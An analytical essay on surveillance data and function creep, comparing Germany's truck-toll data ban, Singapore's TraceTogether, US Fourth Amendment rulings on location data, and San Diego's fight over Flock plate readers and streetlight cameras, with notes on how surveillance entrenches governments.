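Suppose a robotaxi films a cyclist to steer around him. If the company later trains its braking software on the clip, that use probably passes the test, because it is closely linked to the original purpose and hardly affects him. Selling the clip to an insurer that is contesting his injury claim probably fails, because the link is weak, he has no relationship with the company, and he could lose money. But the company makes this judgement itself, and a regulator will usually review it only if someone complains. The regulation also requires companies to tell people about a new purpose, but this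 is of little use to a cyclist whose name the company doesn't know.

The test does not apply if the person consents or if a law authorises the new use. Article 23 lets governments pass such laws to investigate crime or protect national security, provided the laws are necessary and proportionate and set out their scope and safeguards. Police forces work under a separate directive from 2016, and national security lies outside EU law. Under the regulation's preamble, a company may also have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime. A robotaxi operator in Munich whose car filmed a stabbing could therefore send the clip to the police without being asked, and detectives could also demand it under the code of criminal procedure.

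London's exemption certificate used an older British version of the security exception. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made it easier to reuse data for detecting ordinary crime too, by listing crime detection among the purposes that automatically count as compatible. The general rule therefore restricts insurers more than police, and a parliament that wants to keep police from using the data has to write a stricter one.

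### Germany's truck toll

Germany charges lorries by distance for using its motorways. The original toll bill, the Bundestag's *Autobahnmautgesetz für schwere Nutzfahrzeuge*, applied the charge only to vehicles of at least 12 tonnes. To calculate the charge, the operator, Toll Collect, records each lorry's number plate, route, and the place and time of payment. Enforcement officers may also store a picture of the vehicle and the driver's name.

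The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) warned in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005) that these toll records could show where a lorry or its driver had been. It also noted that a picture of the cab can show a passenger, who owes no toll.

The first toll act restricted the use of the data to toll collection and enforcement. In August 2003, after someone stole a container lorry carrying a Toll Collect device, the local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the lorry's toll data. The court read the restriction narrowly, in light of the provisions on telecommunications records in the code of criminal procedure. It issued the order more than a year before the toll started in January 2005.

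The federal data protection commissioner proposed a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence to the toll act forbidding any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other legal provisions. The reference to other provisions was decisive because the general data protection act of the time let public bodies reuse personal data to prosecute crimes, and the code of criminal procedure lets judges order seizures. The toll act took precedence over both because German courts prefer a specific law to a general one and a later law to an earlier one.

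Within a year, the ban kept prosecutors from using toll data to investigate a lorry driver who had used his vehicle to kill someone. Amid public criticism of the ban, the research service considered whether the state's constitutional duty to prosecute crime could override it. The service thought this might be arguable if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, but saw no sign of that in this case. It also noted that judges may not reinterpret a law against its wording and parliament's evident intention. It suggested that lawmakers consider bringing the act into line with the exceptions in general data protection law, which would have allowed prosecutors to use the data.

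Some politicians wanted the same, and a federal interior minister announced a bill to lift the restriction. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union replied in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the legal basis for Toll Collect's work only on condition that the restriction applied. In 2017 the justice ministers were arguing about police use again. Herbert Mertin, who chaired the ministers' meeting, recalled in *Mautdaten* (2017), a statement by the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), that the toll's supporters had sworn the data would be used only for billing.

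Lawmakers took up smaller changes. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag clarified the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence when officials recover unpaid tolls or impose fines. A 2023 bill in the Bundestag extended the toll to lorries over 3.5 tonnes and provided for the use of pseudonymised toll data, in which codes replace number plates. The use of pseudonymised data may matter more than it seems to, because an analyst can easily guess whose lorry it is if the same code leaves the same depot every morning.

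The toll act changed again in December 2025, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the federal law gazette. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber of the state governments, had received a bill giving officials a legal basis for using data from drivers who book through an app on their own phones, but only to check that the drivers had paid the toll.

The toll therefore covers many more vehicles and kinds of device than it did at first. Toll Collect's *Data protection* page still lists toll collection and enforcement as the reasons for processing the data. In July 2026 the hauliers' association BGL was lobbying to open the data for checks on cabotage, which is domestic haulage by foreign firms, according to the Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026). The request suggests that inspectors did not already have this access. It also suggests that the people in a database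 may not always defend its limits, since hauliers who obey the rules can gain from exposing competitors who don't.

### TraceTogether

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to help health officials find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Phones with the app exchanged coded Bluetooth signals with nearby phones and kept a log of these encounters for 25 days. Officials asked for the log only if the owner tested positive. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same. TraceTogether's privacy statement limited the data to contact tracing, and in June 2020 the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were "purely for contact tracing".

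On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them order people to hand over evidence. By then nearly four in five residents had joined. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise, and that the police had used the power once, in a murder investigation. Storing data on the device defeats a geofence request to Google, but it gave little protection here because the police could order whoever held the log to surrender it.

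Parliament passed a law on 2 February, less than a month after the disclosure. It restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping, killings and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law also required the government to delete the data once the pandemic was over, and the system closed in 2023.

The purpose limit in Germany's original toll act failed in Gummersbach in much the same way as Singapore's privacy statement later did against the Criminal Procedure Code. In both countries, investigators had a general power to demand evidence, and that power prevailed because the rule on purpose didn't mention it. The German rule held after 2004 because parliament had explicitly excluded seizure.

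German lawmakers shut the police out completely, while Singapore's did so only in part. The reason is less obvious, but timing probably helped. A German official whose job was to look for such gaps found Germany's in a case about a single stolen lorry, before the toll began. Singapore's gap became public ten months after the launch, when the police had already used it. To shut them out completely, ministers would have had to tell them to ignore evidence in the next murder case.

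Germany and Singapore also had different constitutional backgrounds. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1983 that when the state compels people to provide personal data, the legislature must define the purpose precisely. The research service adds that the state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has not yet decided. Singapore's constitution has no express right to privacy, and its data protection act does not bind government agencies.

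But the German police also gave up much less, because toll records cover lorries, whereas TraceTogether recorded the encounters of most of the population. The toll ban is good evidence that a carefully worded statute can hold for two decades, but weak evidence that this one would have held if the system had tracked every private car.

### Bank records and phone masts

The United States has no general law on purpose limitation, so the main limit on police access to a company's records is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The police usually need a warrant if obtaining a record counts as a search, but otherwise a subpoena or an informal request may be enough. To decide what counts as a search, the Supreme Court has asked since 1967 whether the person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

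The third-party doctrine long excluded information that people give to a company from Fourth Amendment protection. It comes from two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Miller*, the Court reasoned that a bank customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass his cheques and deposit slips to the government. *Smith* concerned the phone numbers a person dials.

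*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained a suspect's phone-mast records from his phone companies without a warrant. The records located him an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining them was a search, because they were far more revealing than a bank slip and because people do not really choose to share records that they cannot avoid creating when they use a mobile phone. The ruling covered seven or more days of records and left shorter periods undecided.

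### *Chatrie v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, dealt with two hours. In May 2019 a man with a gun had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later the police still had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History. It covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which also took in a church. The search had three steps:

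1. Google supplied anonymous locations for the 19 phones that had been in the circle during the hour around the robbery.
2. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle.
3. Officers picked three of the nine, and Google supplied names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and afterwards went toward a residential area. No judge reviewed the officers' choices at the second and third steps. According to Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, the officers at first wanted more data on all 19 phones and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine phones they chose had been to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

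Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the police had conducted a search. Location History was more precise than the phone-mast records in *Carpenter* and recorded people's locations far more often. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to matter. Kagan replied that a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that whether the police conducted a search doesn't depend on how much they find. A short request also isn't modest if the police can choose any two hours from a database of everyone's movements.

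The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had switched the feature on himself. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a phone requires them to agree to something, so if each agreement counted as giving up privacy, the doctrine would also cover their emails and photographs.

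The vote was six to three, but only five justices shared this reasoning. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the location data were Chatrie's property, because Chatrie could edit them, delete them and keep others out. Justice Alito, joined in part by Justices Thomas and Barrett, dissented. He thought *Carpenter* should not reach two hours of voluntarily disclosed movements around a credit union. He also asked why police should now need a warrant for a phone's location but still not for bank records, which show which clinics and churches a person pays. Kagan did not really answer that question. Barrett wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter* itself but thought Chatrie lost under it.

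The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether each step was supported by probable cause and described specifically enough in the warrant. Jackson and Justice Sotomayor would already have ruled against the second and third steps. EFF notes that another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2024 that the Constitution prohibits geofence warrants altogether. Google once received many such warrants, with 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 two years later.

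The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence from a faulty warrant if officers reasonably relied on it, and NC Criminal Law expects this exception to apply. Alito lists evidence that the location data may have led to, including a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in cash and a confession. He may be right that the ruling will not affect the conviction, but it sets a rule for every police force in the country to follow in future cases.

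### License plate readers

Courts have had difficulty extending the privacy protection for phone location records to license plate reader records, because a phone goes into the house with its owner while a plate reader records a car on a public road. In 2020 the highest court of Massachusetts held that searching the records of four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod did not invade anyone's privacy, but added that searching the records of enough cameras in enough places would.

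A major ruling in 2026 concerned Norfolk, Virginia, which has more than 170 Flock cameras. Two drivers sued the city with help from the Institute for Justice. In 2025, federal judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the case because the surveillance they alleged plausibly resembled that in *Carpenter*. In January 2026, after reviewing the evidence, he ruled for the city, finding that the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a person's movements. They had recorded one of the drivers, Lee Schmidt, 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day.

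| Record | Points per person per day | Precision | Follows people indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone masts (*Carpenter*) | 101 | An eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Yes, roughly |
| Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | Up to 720 | About 20 metres | Yes, sometimes to the floor |
| Norfolk's plate readers | About 4 for Schmidt | The camera's exact position | No |

Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*. The city's position is now weaker in one respect, because after *Chatrie* a city can no longer defend a search by pointing out that an officer looked at only one afternoon. But *Chatrie* doesn't resolve the larger difficulty for people challenging Flock searches. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts*, a 1983 case in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car, partly because that car had stayed in plain view on public roads, and the cars that Flock records are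 also in plain view on public roads.

A threshold of "enough cameras" is also hard to apply, because a city can approach it one camera at a time and no single purchase clearly makes a warrant necessary. It is unclear which cameras count. A Norfolk detective who can search only Norfolk's cameras sees a driver at a few points a day, while one who can search a national network of more than 80,000 cameras sees much more of a driver who travels. If courts count only the cameras a city owns, police departments could stay below the threshold indefinitely by pooling access to their cameras.

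### Robotaxi video of people with no account

After *Chatrie*, a Waymo rider has a fairly strong Fourth Amendment claim to privacy in trip records. Rides are booked through a phone app and recorded under an account, and Justice Kagan mentions ride-sharing apps among those that track their users. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), concludes that subpoenas are no longer enough to obtain location data from mobile devices. Waymo accepts subpoenas as well as warrants, so it may have to tighten its policy for riders' trip histories. However, a car's log of where it drove is not quite the same as a phone's location, and a company could argue that it needs a record of each trip to charge for it.

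The third-party doctrine fits the pedestrian at the crossing poorly because she gave Waymo no information. Even if the government cannot rely on that exception, she would still have to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and *Chatrie* is less useful to her on that question.

Kagan relied partly on the idea that Location History is the user's own, like a personal journal stored on Google's servers. The pedestrian can't view or edit Waymo's video. She might still win, since the phone customers in *Carpenter* had never looked at their cell-tower records either. But she would probably lose Gorsuch's vote, because she has none of the rights over the footage that made Chatrie's data his property. She would then need the votes of all five other justices who sided with Chatrie.

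The bigger obstacle is that a robotaxi on a public street films what any passer-by could see, and the Court treated that as crucial when it distinguished *Knotts*. However, five justices accepted in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that long-term GPS tracking of a car invades privacy even if the car never leaves public roads. Before such technology, the police could follow someone for weeks only at great expense, so people reasonably assumed that they wouldn't. Kagan also stressed that Location History let police look back in time at any place that later interested them. Video from a street that robotaxis pass every few minutes lets police do nearly the same.

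Whether police have conducted a search probably depends on how they use the archive. A clip of a Jeep leaving a crash is much like a shop's security tape, and obtaining it is unlikely to count as a search. Running face recognition over six months of a fleet's footage to list everywhere one woman had been would be the kind of long-term tracking at issue in *Carpenter* and *Jones*, though with more gaps. The warrant in the Chandler hit-and-run case, which covered every van in a square mile over half an hour, falls somewhere between. Under *Chatrie*, protection for a type of record covers even short periods, but no court has yet ruled that fleet footage has that protection.

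Police now need a warrant to find out whose phones were near a robbery, and some courts will refuse to uphold it, but they may need only a company's cooperation to find out whose faces were there. Police who can no longer get lists of phones have a reason to ask for faces more often. Waymo's preference for a warrant would then provide a safeguard that the Constitution doesn't.

### Sellers, emergencies and repeal

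Even where the Fourth Amendment applies, it restrains the government, not companies. ZwillGen makes this point about online services, and it also applies to robotaxi operators. Waymo broke no constitutional rule when it called the police about the teenagers in San Mateo. The U.S. Supreme Court also allowed for warrantless searches in emergencies.

Sales of location data are a larger gap. EFF points out that data brokers gather locations from many phone apps and supply them to the police. *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had compelled Google to produce, so it doesn't directly settle whether they may buy such data. The Court also didn't explain what kind of consent would make location data "truly shared", and companies that sell the data have an incentive to write consent screens that meet the standard.

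Enforcement is also uneven. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence, but only if there is a prosecution and the defence learns where the evidence came from. That remedy does not reach an officer who looks up a former partner, because the result never goes to court. The German ban works partly because the data are held by an operator that must refuse requests for them. A police department searching its own plate readers does not have to go through an outside operator. Singapore's criminal penalty suits that situation better, as long as somebody checks the logs.

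Legislatures can also repeal a rule on use and open the records collected under it, which they cannot do with records already deleted. As the toll act stood in 2005, officials could keep some records for three to six years to run and check the system. If parliament repealed the ban on seizure, prosecutors could ask for journeys that drivers had made while the ban was in force. The broken promise about TraceTogether data exposed much less, because no phone held more than 25 days of encounters. A parliament could open a database fairly by applying the new law only to records made after it took effect.

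## Approval before installation and the difficulty of removal

Germany and Singapore restricted how officials could use records that a system would produce anyway. A city can also decide not to install the system. Refusing is easiest before anyone signs a contract, and removing the system usually becomes harder with every year it runs.

### How a camera network becomes hard to remove

Lock-in occurs when contracts, habits and dependence make an installed system hard to remove. It can begin before a city has spent anything. Live Science notes that vendors entice police with free trials that bypass local oversight laws, presumably because only a purchase triggers those laws. By the time a council votes, officers have used the cameras for months and can name cases in which the cameras helped.

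Johnson City, Tennessee, signed a ten-year, $8 million contract with Flock in 2025. It costs about $800,000 a year until 2035, so later councils will have to cover part of the cost. How tightly such a contract binds a city depends on its exit clause as well as its length, and some cities can leave easily. Midland, Texas, voted to give Flock 60 days' notice, and Manvel, Texas, voted to give 30, according to a database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm behind the Norfolk lawsuit.

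Even when a council can easily end a surveillance program, it may be reluctant to abandon something it has already paid for. San Diego's second camera network, which the city approved in 2023, cost $3.5 million for installation and the first year of service, and $1.4 million for 2025. The city had paid about 70% of the two-year total before the second year began. Removing the cameras would not have recovered that money, so the decision each year should have depended on whether another year of service was worth the fee. But members who voted for the purchase have a reason to avoid calling it a mistake, and a police chief can fairly say that the expensive part is already paid for.

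Officers and courts also come to depend on the system. San Diego's police told the city's privacy board that recorded video is the most compelling evidence at trial because jurors have come to expect it. If so, removing the cameras may leave prosecutors worse off than if the cameras had never been installed.

Shared access makes other towns depend on a city's cameras too. When a city leaves Flock's national lookup, detectives elsewhere lose access to its cameras, and the city may lose access to far more cameras than it owns. The city also can't take its residents out of the network if neighbouring towns keep their cameras, as the town of Newburgh, New York, did after the city of Newburgh cancelled its contract.

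The last step is approval of a system already in daily use. A council that refuses at this stage has to switch the system off instead of just leaving things as they were, and its members may be blamed for the next crime the police fail to solve. Surveillance ordinances are meant to prevent this by requiring an impact report, public hearings and a vote before a city buys a system.

### What San Diego's ordinance requires

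San Diego passed one of these laws in August 2022, almost two years after the mayor cut off police access to the streetlight cameras. Its name is the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. A department that wants a new surveillance technology has to:

1. write an impact report, which must include the manufacturer's description of the product, the security measures, the outside companies that will handle the data, the alternatives and the experience of other cities
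2. write a use policy that lists the permitted uses, who has access and how the data may be shared
3. present the technology at a public meeting in each of the nine council districts
4. submit both documents to a new Privacy Advisory Board, which makes a recommendation
5. win a vote of the council, which then reviews the technology every year

The board only advises. The council also accepted an amendment sought by the police that exempted officers assigned to federal task forces. Technology already in use had to go through the same process within a year.

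The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board first met in March 2023, and a month later the police notified it that they wanted cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights. The board's draft memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, lists gaps in the proposal. The police named the camera supplier, Ubicquia, only on 30 May, and did not name the plate reader company at all. They provided no contract and no measure of success, and said only that no other vendor offered all the functions in one product when addressing alternatives. Ubicquia would also use the city's data to train its computer vision model, but the proposal did not address the risks of Ubicquia's AI.

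The ordinance was partly at fault. Wray (2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*) reports that the board wanted to know about vendors before it decided, but staff needed the council's approval before they could engage one. The board could have asked for a second vote once the police had chosen a company. Instead it recommended that the council reject the proposal, but the council approved the 500 cameras later that year.

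The unnamed plate reader company turned out to be Flock. In its memo before the purchase, the board had asked for the name because many vendors share data with immigration authorities and with police in other states. The council bought the system without an answer, and outside access to plate data later became the main controversy.

### Three hundred technologies and one deadline

The review of existing technology went no better. By July 2023, two months before the deadline, city staff had identified more than 300 technologies that the ordinance covered, and none had completed the process. Holding nine meetings for each would have required about 2,700 meetings. One resident told the council that five people had attended the meeting about body cameras, along with two police officers, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*.

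The council extended the deadline to September 2026. To meet it, the city would have had to review seven or eight technologies a month. At nine meetings each, that is about three meetings every working day. Members also removed internal administrative systems, such as software for tracking job applicants, from the review. This was reasonable, since reviewing recruitment software leaves the board less time for plate readers.

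Without the extension, the city would probably have had to pause tools that departments used every day. This was a simple case of lock-in, because the ordinance required the city to switch off any tool that had not been reviewed, and the council changed it before that could happen. A law with a shorter list might have been harder to postpone, for example one that covered only systems that record identifiable people in public places and started with the oldest contracts.

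### Renewal after unauthorised access

Between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, soon after the plate readers went live, outside agencies accessed the data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation. The police department stated in its annual report for 2024, which the ordinance requires, that there had been no breaches or unauthorised access. Tamrat, a reporter for the local newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, writes that Scott Wahl, the police chief, addressed the episode only when a council member asked about it, and called it "an honest miss".

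The same annual report did disclose that the police had shared plate data with federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, for criminal investigations it described as unrelated to immigration. A California law from the 2015–16 session forbids police from sharing such data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The state's attorney general sued the neighbouring city of El Cajon in October 2025 for allegedly doing so.

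In November 2025 the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that San Diego stop using Flock, citing the omission. A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the recommendation. On 9 December, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted 5–3 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies. It added two conditions that staff had proposed. Contractors would have to tell the city within 24 hours of receiving a federal or out-of-state warrant for plate data, and audits would become weekly instead of quarterly.

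Supporters could cite the police, who said the plate readers had assisted more than 600 investigations and helped them make more than 420 arrests and recover $5.8 million in stolen property. Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted against renewal, did not dispute that the readers were effective. But "assisted" is as vague here as it was in the city's earlier list of streetlight cases.

The vote exposed a weakness in annual reviews, because the department under review writes the report. An outside auditor with access to the search logs would probably have found 13,000 unauthorised searches easily. The requirement still had some value because it produced a false statement that opponents could quote.

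### The reversal of November 2026

In June 2026 a majority of the council again voted to continue the Flock contract. Five months later the council ended it without a single vote in favour. In between, several things happened that had little to do with the ordinance:

- In September the local ACLU foundation sued the city and its police over the cameras.
- In October Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the contract, withdrew his support because residents feared that immigration agents were using the data. A committee then voted to end the contract, though, as Bowen reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (2026), the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision.
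- On 12 November news broke that the police had used the plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly in a relationship.

Raul Campillo, a former supporter, changed sides within a day, giving opponents the six of nine votes they needed to override a veto. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS report republished by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), records that Mayor Todd Gloria then promised not to use his veto. In October he had said that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals. PANA had campaigned against the cameras.

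On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other police technologies, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

The police said the tracking was permitted because the authorised uses of the readers included investigations of officer misconduct, and that they had used the readers in six such cases. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* for the streetlight cameras lists "internal personnel investigations" among its permitted uses. If the plate reader policy is similar, the council members who called the tracking inappropriate were objecting to a use they had approved. The board had warned in 2023 that the permitted uses were vague and open-ended, so a closer reading of the documents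 before purchase might have raised the issue three years earlier.

The shutdown was much quicker than the one in 2020, when the supplier resisted over an unpaid bill. By noon on 17 November, all officers except two administrators had lost access, and Flock confirmed three days later that it had disconnected its service. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a copy of a San Diego Union-Tribune article, reports that Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost to the city and that data police had not already saved as evidence would be deleted. It is unclear whether the contract required Ubicquia to remove the cameras for free or the company wanted to avoid another dispute.

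Varela (2026), writing for an advocacy group that opposes the cameras, reports in *Another Big Win Against Flock in San Diego* that San Diego is the largest American city to have shut down a mounted plate reader network. The ordinance helped. In 2020 the council had to cut off the programme's funding, whereas in 2026 it had a scheduled annual vote on whether to authorise the cameras, which the council president moved forward by a month. But the ordinance did not change anyone's mind. Eleven months earlier, under the same law and with the same advice from the same board, the council had voted 5–3 for the cameras. National politics, a scandal and a coalition that had kept going since the first streetlight dispute changed the result.

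San Diego's detectives still need video but no longer have the city's cameras, so they are now more likely to ask Waymo for footage when one of its cars has passed a hit-and-run.

### Ordinances in other cities

In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and surveyed those of five other cities. They found that the laws made departments describe their technology in detail and consult the public, but in some notable cases city employees did not recognise that the systems they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. An impact report can cover only what the department understands about the technology, and the vendor has little reason to tell it what it has missed.

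Voters can also move approval to a later stage. San Francisco adopted its ordinance in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. Officers can therefore become used to a system before the city's elected supervisors consider it, as they can during a vendor's free trial. Police departments can reasonably argue that a council learns more from a year of real use than from a sales presentation. That argument would be stronger if the department had to state in advance what result would count as failure.

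Research on these ordinances mostly describes their wording and procedures, and does not show whether cities that have them end up with less surveillance than similar cities without them. San Diego's experience doesn't answer this either, because many cities removed plate readers in the same months, often by a simple vote or a police chief's announcement.

### The cancellations of 2025 and 2026

The Institute for Justice keeps the best public count of local governments that have cancelled or not renewed a plate reader contract. It campaigns for a warrant requirement, but it links each entry to a source. By 22 October 2026, before San Diego's vote, it listed 284 governments that had done so since the beginning of 2025. The count leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another provider.

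Most of these terminations happened quickly. In February 2026, NPR counted at least 30 localities with terminations since the beginning of 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) cites a count by the nonprofit Secure Justice of more than 90 terminations in August alone.

The 88 most recent places in the Institute for Justice's list, not counting a duplicate entry for Newburgh, all cancelled in September or October. They ended their contracts as follows:

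| How the contract ended | Places |
|---|---|
| Early termination | 60 |
| Expiry without renewal | 19 |
| Council withdrew the funding | 7 |
| Cancelled before installation | 2 |

About two-thirds of the places on the list left before their contracts ended, so a long contract does not seem to stop a determined city from leaving. However, the list includes only places that left, so it can't show how many others wanted to leave but found it too expensive.

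Residents' objections and distrust of data sharing are the most common reasons for dropping Flock cameras. Hutto, Texas, objected that outside agencies using its data were not bound by its police department's policies. A captain in Oneida County, Wisconsin, could not say with confidence where all the data was going. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, also dropped the cameras because of unauthorised access. Others had more ordinary reasons. Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut", and Maries County, Missouri, cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

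In about a quarter of the 88 places, the police chief, the sheriff or their department announced the decision. This suggests that police do not always fight to keep a system they have used. Some chiefs seem to have decided that the cameras' help in solving cases was not worth the loss of public trust. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, said the department could not convince the public to trust Flock.

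State governments caused a few of the cancellations. In late August 2026, Texas's governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had quietly spent $30 million on them from a tax on car insurance. Florida barred plate readers from state highways a few days later. Three Texas governments on the list cite the loss of state money, and two Florida cities cite the highway ban. State money also helps explain how the cameras spread, because a town that pays little for them has less reason to debate them.

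Shared access makes Flock's network less useful as members leave, so the feature that locked cities in may also speed up their exit. Richmond, Virginia, paid Flock more than $1 million between October 2024 and November 2025 and extended its contract despite opposition. In October 2026 the mayor announced that the city would not renew the contract when it expires in July 2027, because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighbouring Henrico County cancelled in the same month.

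Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so 284 cancellations are equivalent to about 6% of them. It also told TechSpot (2026) that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one this year. The same article reports 165 cancellations in roughly the first eight months of 2026. At ten to one, that would mean about 1,650 new cities, which is a lot for a company with about 5,000 customers. Flock may not count contracts that ended early as nonrenewals, and it has not disclosed how many new customers it has.

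Some cities that dropped Flock switched to another vendor's plate readers, while others rejected a replacement. Denver cancelled its Flock contract and awarded a plate reader contract to Axon, a maker of police body cameras, in March 2026, according to breached.company (2026), a minor security website. Englewood, a Denver suburb, cancelled with Flock in September and rejected a proposal to use Axon instead. Albany, California, voted against Motorola plate readers three days before its Flock contract ran out. Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew with Flock because the contract gave the company ownership of the data, but they were still negotiating with it in September. The Institute for Justice excludes vendor switches from its list, so the list cannot show how common they are.

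Drivers in Denver gain little if Axon's cameras record the same plates, and the records are kept as long and shared as widely as the previous vendor's were. The council's decision would matter more if it also set rules for the next vendor. El Paso, Texas, shut down its 150 cameras and prohibited officials from installing more without city council approval. Los Angeles's police commission now requires public input and a vote before any new plate reader contract.

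Several towns did not rely on the vendor to switch off their cameras. Union Township, Ohio, and Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, decided to cover theirs with bags until the cameras were removed. The method is crude, but residents can see from the pavement whether a camera is covered.

### Surveillance that protects a government

The American cancellations depended on open meetings, public records, reporters and elections. A government that can avoid these may use surveillance to stay in power, which makes the surveillance even harder to remove. This entrenchment differs from lock-in because the system protects the people who control it, which gives them a strong reason to keep it.

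Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman looked for this effect in *AI-tocracy*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2023. They combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest from a global database of news reports. Local authorities bought more face recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

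It is harder to show that the purchases then reduced protest. Places with more protest buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause unrest. The economists instead looked at weather that makes protests more likely, since local officials can't control it. This weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than in places that had not.

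They also found that after a firm won a face recognition contract with the police, it produced about 50 percent more software products over the next two years, for both commercial customers and the government. The contracts gave the government a means of control and strengthened the industry that supplied it.

The weather comparison has limits. Areas that invested heavily in face recognition may also have policed more strictly in other ways, which could account for some of the effect. News reports miss protests that censors hide, so the estimate would be too large if the best-equipped police were also the best at keeping protests out of the news. The study also measures local unrest, not whether a government survives.

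The first step does not always lead to the second. San Diego police also used cameras during protests, in the summer of 2020, but those protests strengthened the campaign that shut the cameras off. Residents in China had no council that could withhold funding for the cameras.

In a June 2026 comparison, Sania and colleagues traced six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use, and looked for features that help governments act in authoritarian ways. They had expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both.

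| System | Place | What it does | Main concern in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Records license plates | Vague search reasons make audits ineffective |
| Live face recognition vans | Britain | Scan crowds for suspects | Officers have wide discretion over when use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests |
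| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends targets to the Israeli military | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each check |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Pools police, medical, utility and location data | Simple rules lead to detention, mainly of Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by face recognition | Police used it to find protesters |

Sfera is the clearest case of function creep among the six. Officials introduced it to make paying for the metro easier. By 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported being arrested before major holidays, when no protest had taken place. Russia's law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence agencies, so no purpose limit prevented these uses.

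The comparison is better for describing how systems are misused than for measuring how often. The researchers chose systems that were already controversial and well documented, and left the features that might prevent abuse for later work. Finding the same features in Moscow and in American suburbs therefore doesn't show that the outcomes are similar, especially since Moscow commuters can't ask a council to cancel Sfera.

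Their account of Flock is also out of date, since they did most of their research in July and August 2025. They listed it among the systems that were still expanding, and argued that a network with no central decision-maker is harder to dismantle. This has proved only partly true. Nobody could switch off the whole network, but hundreds of local governments could each leave it, and Richmond's decision shows that these departures can together shrink the network.

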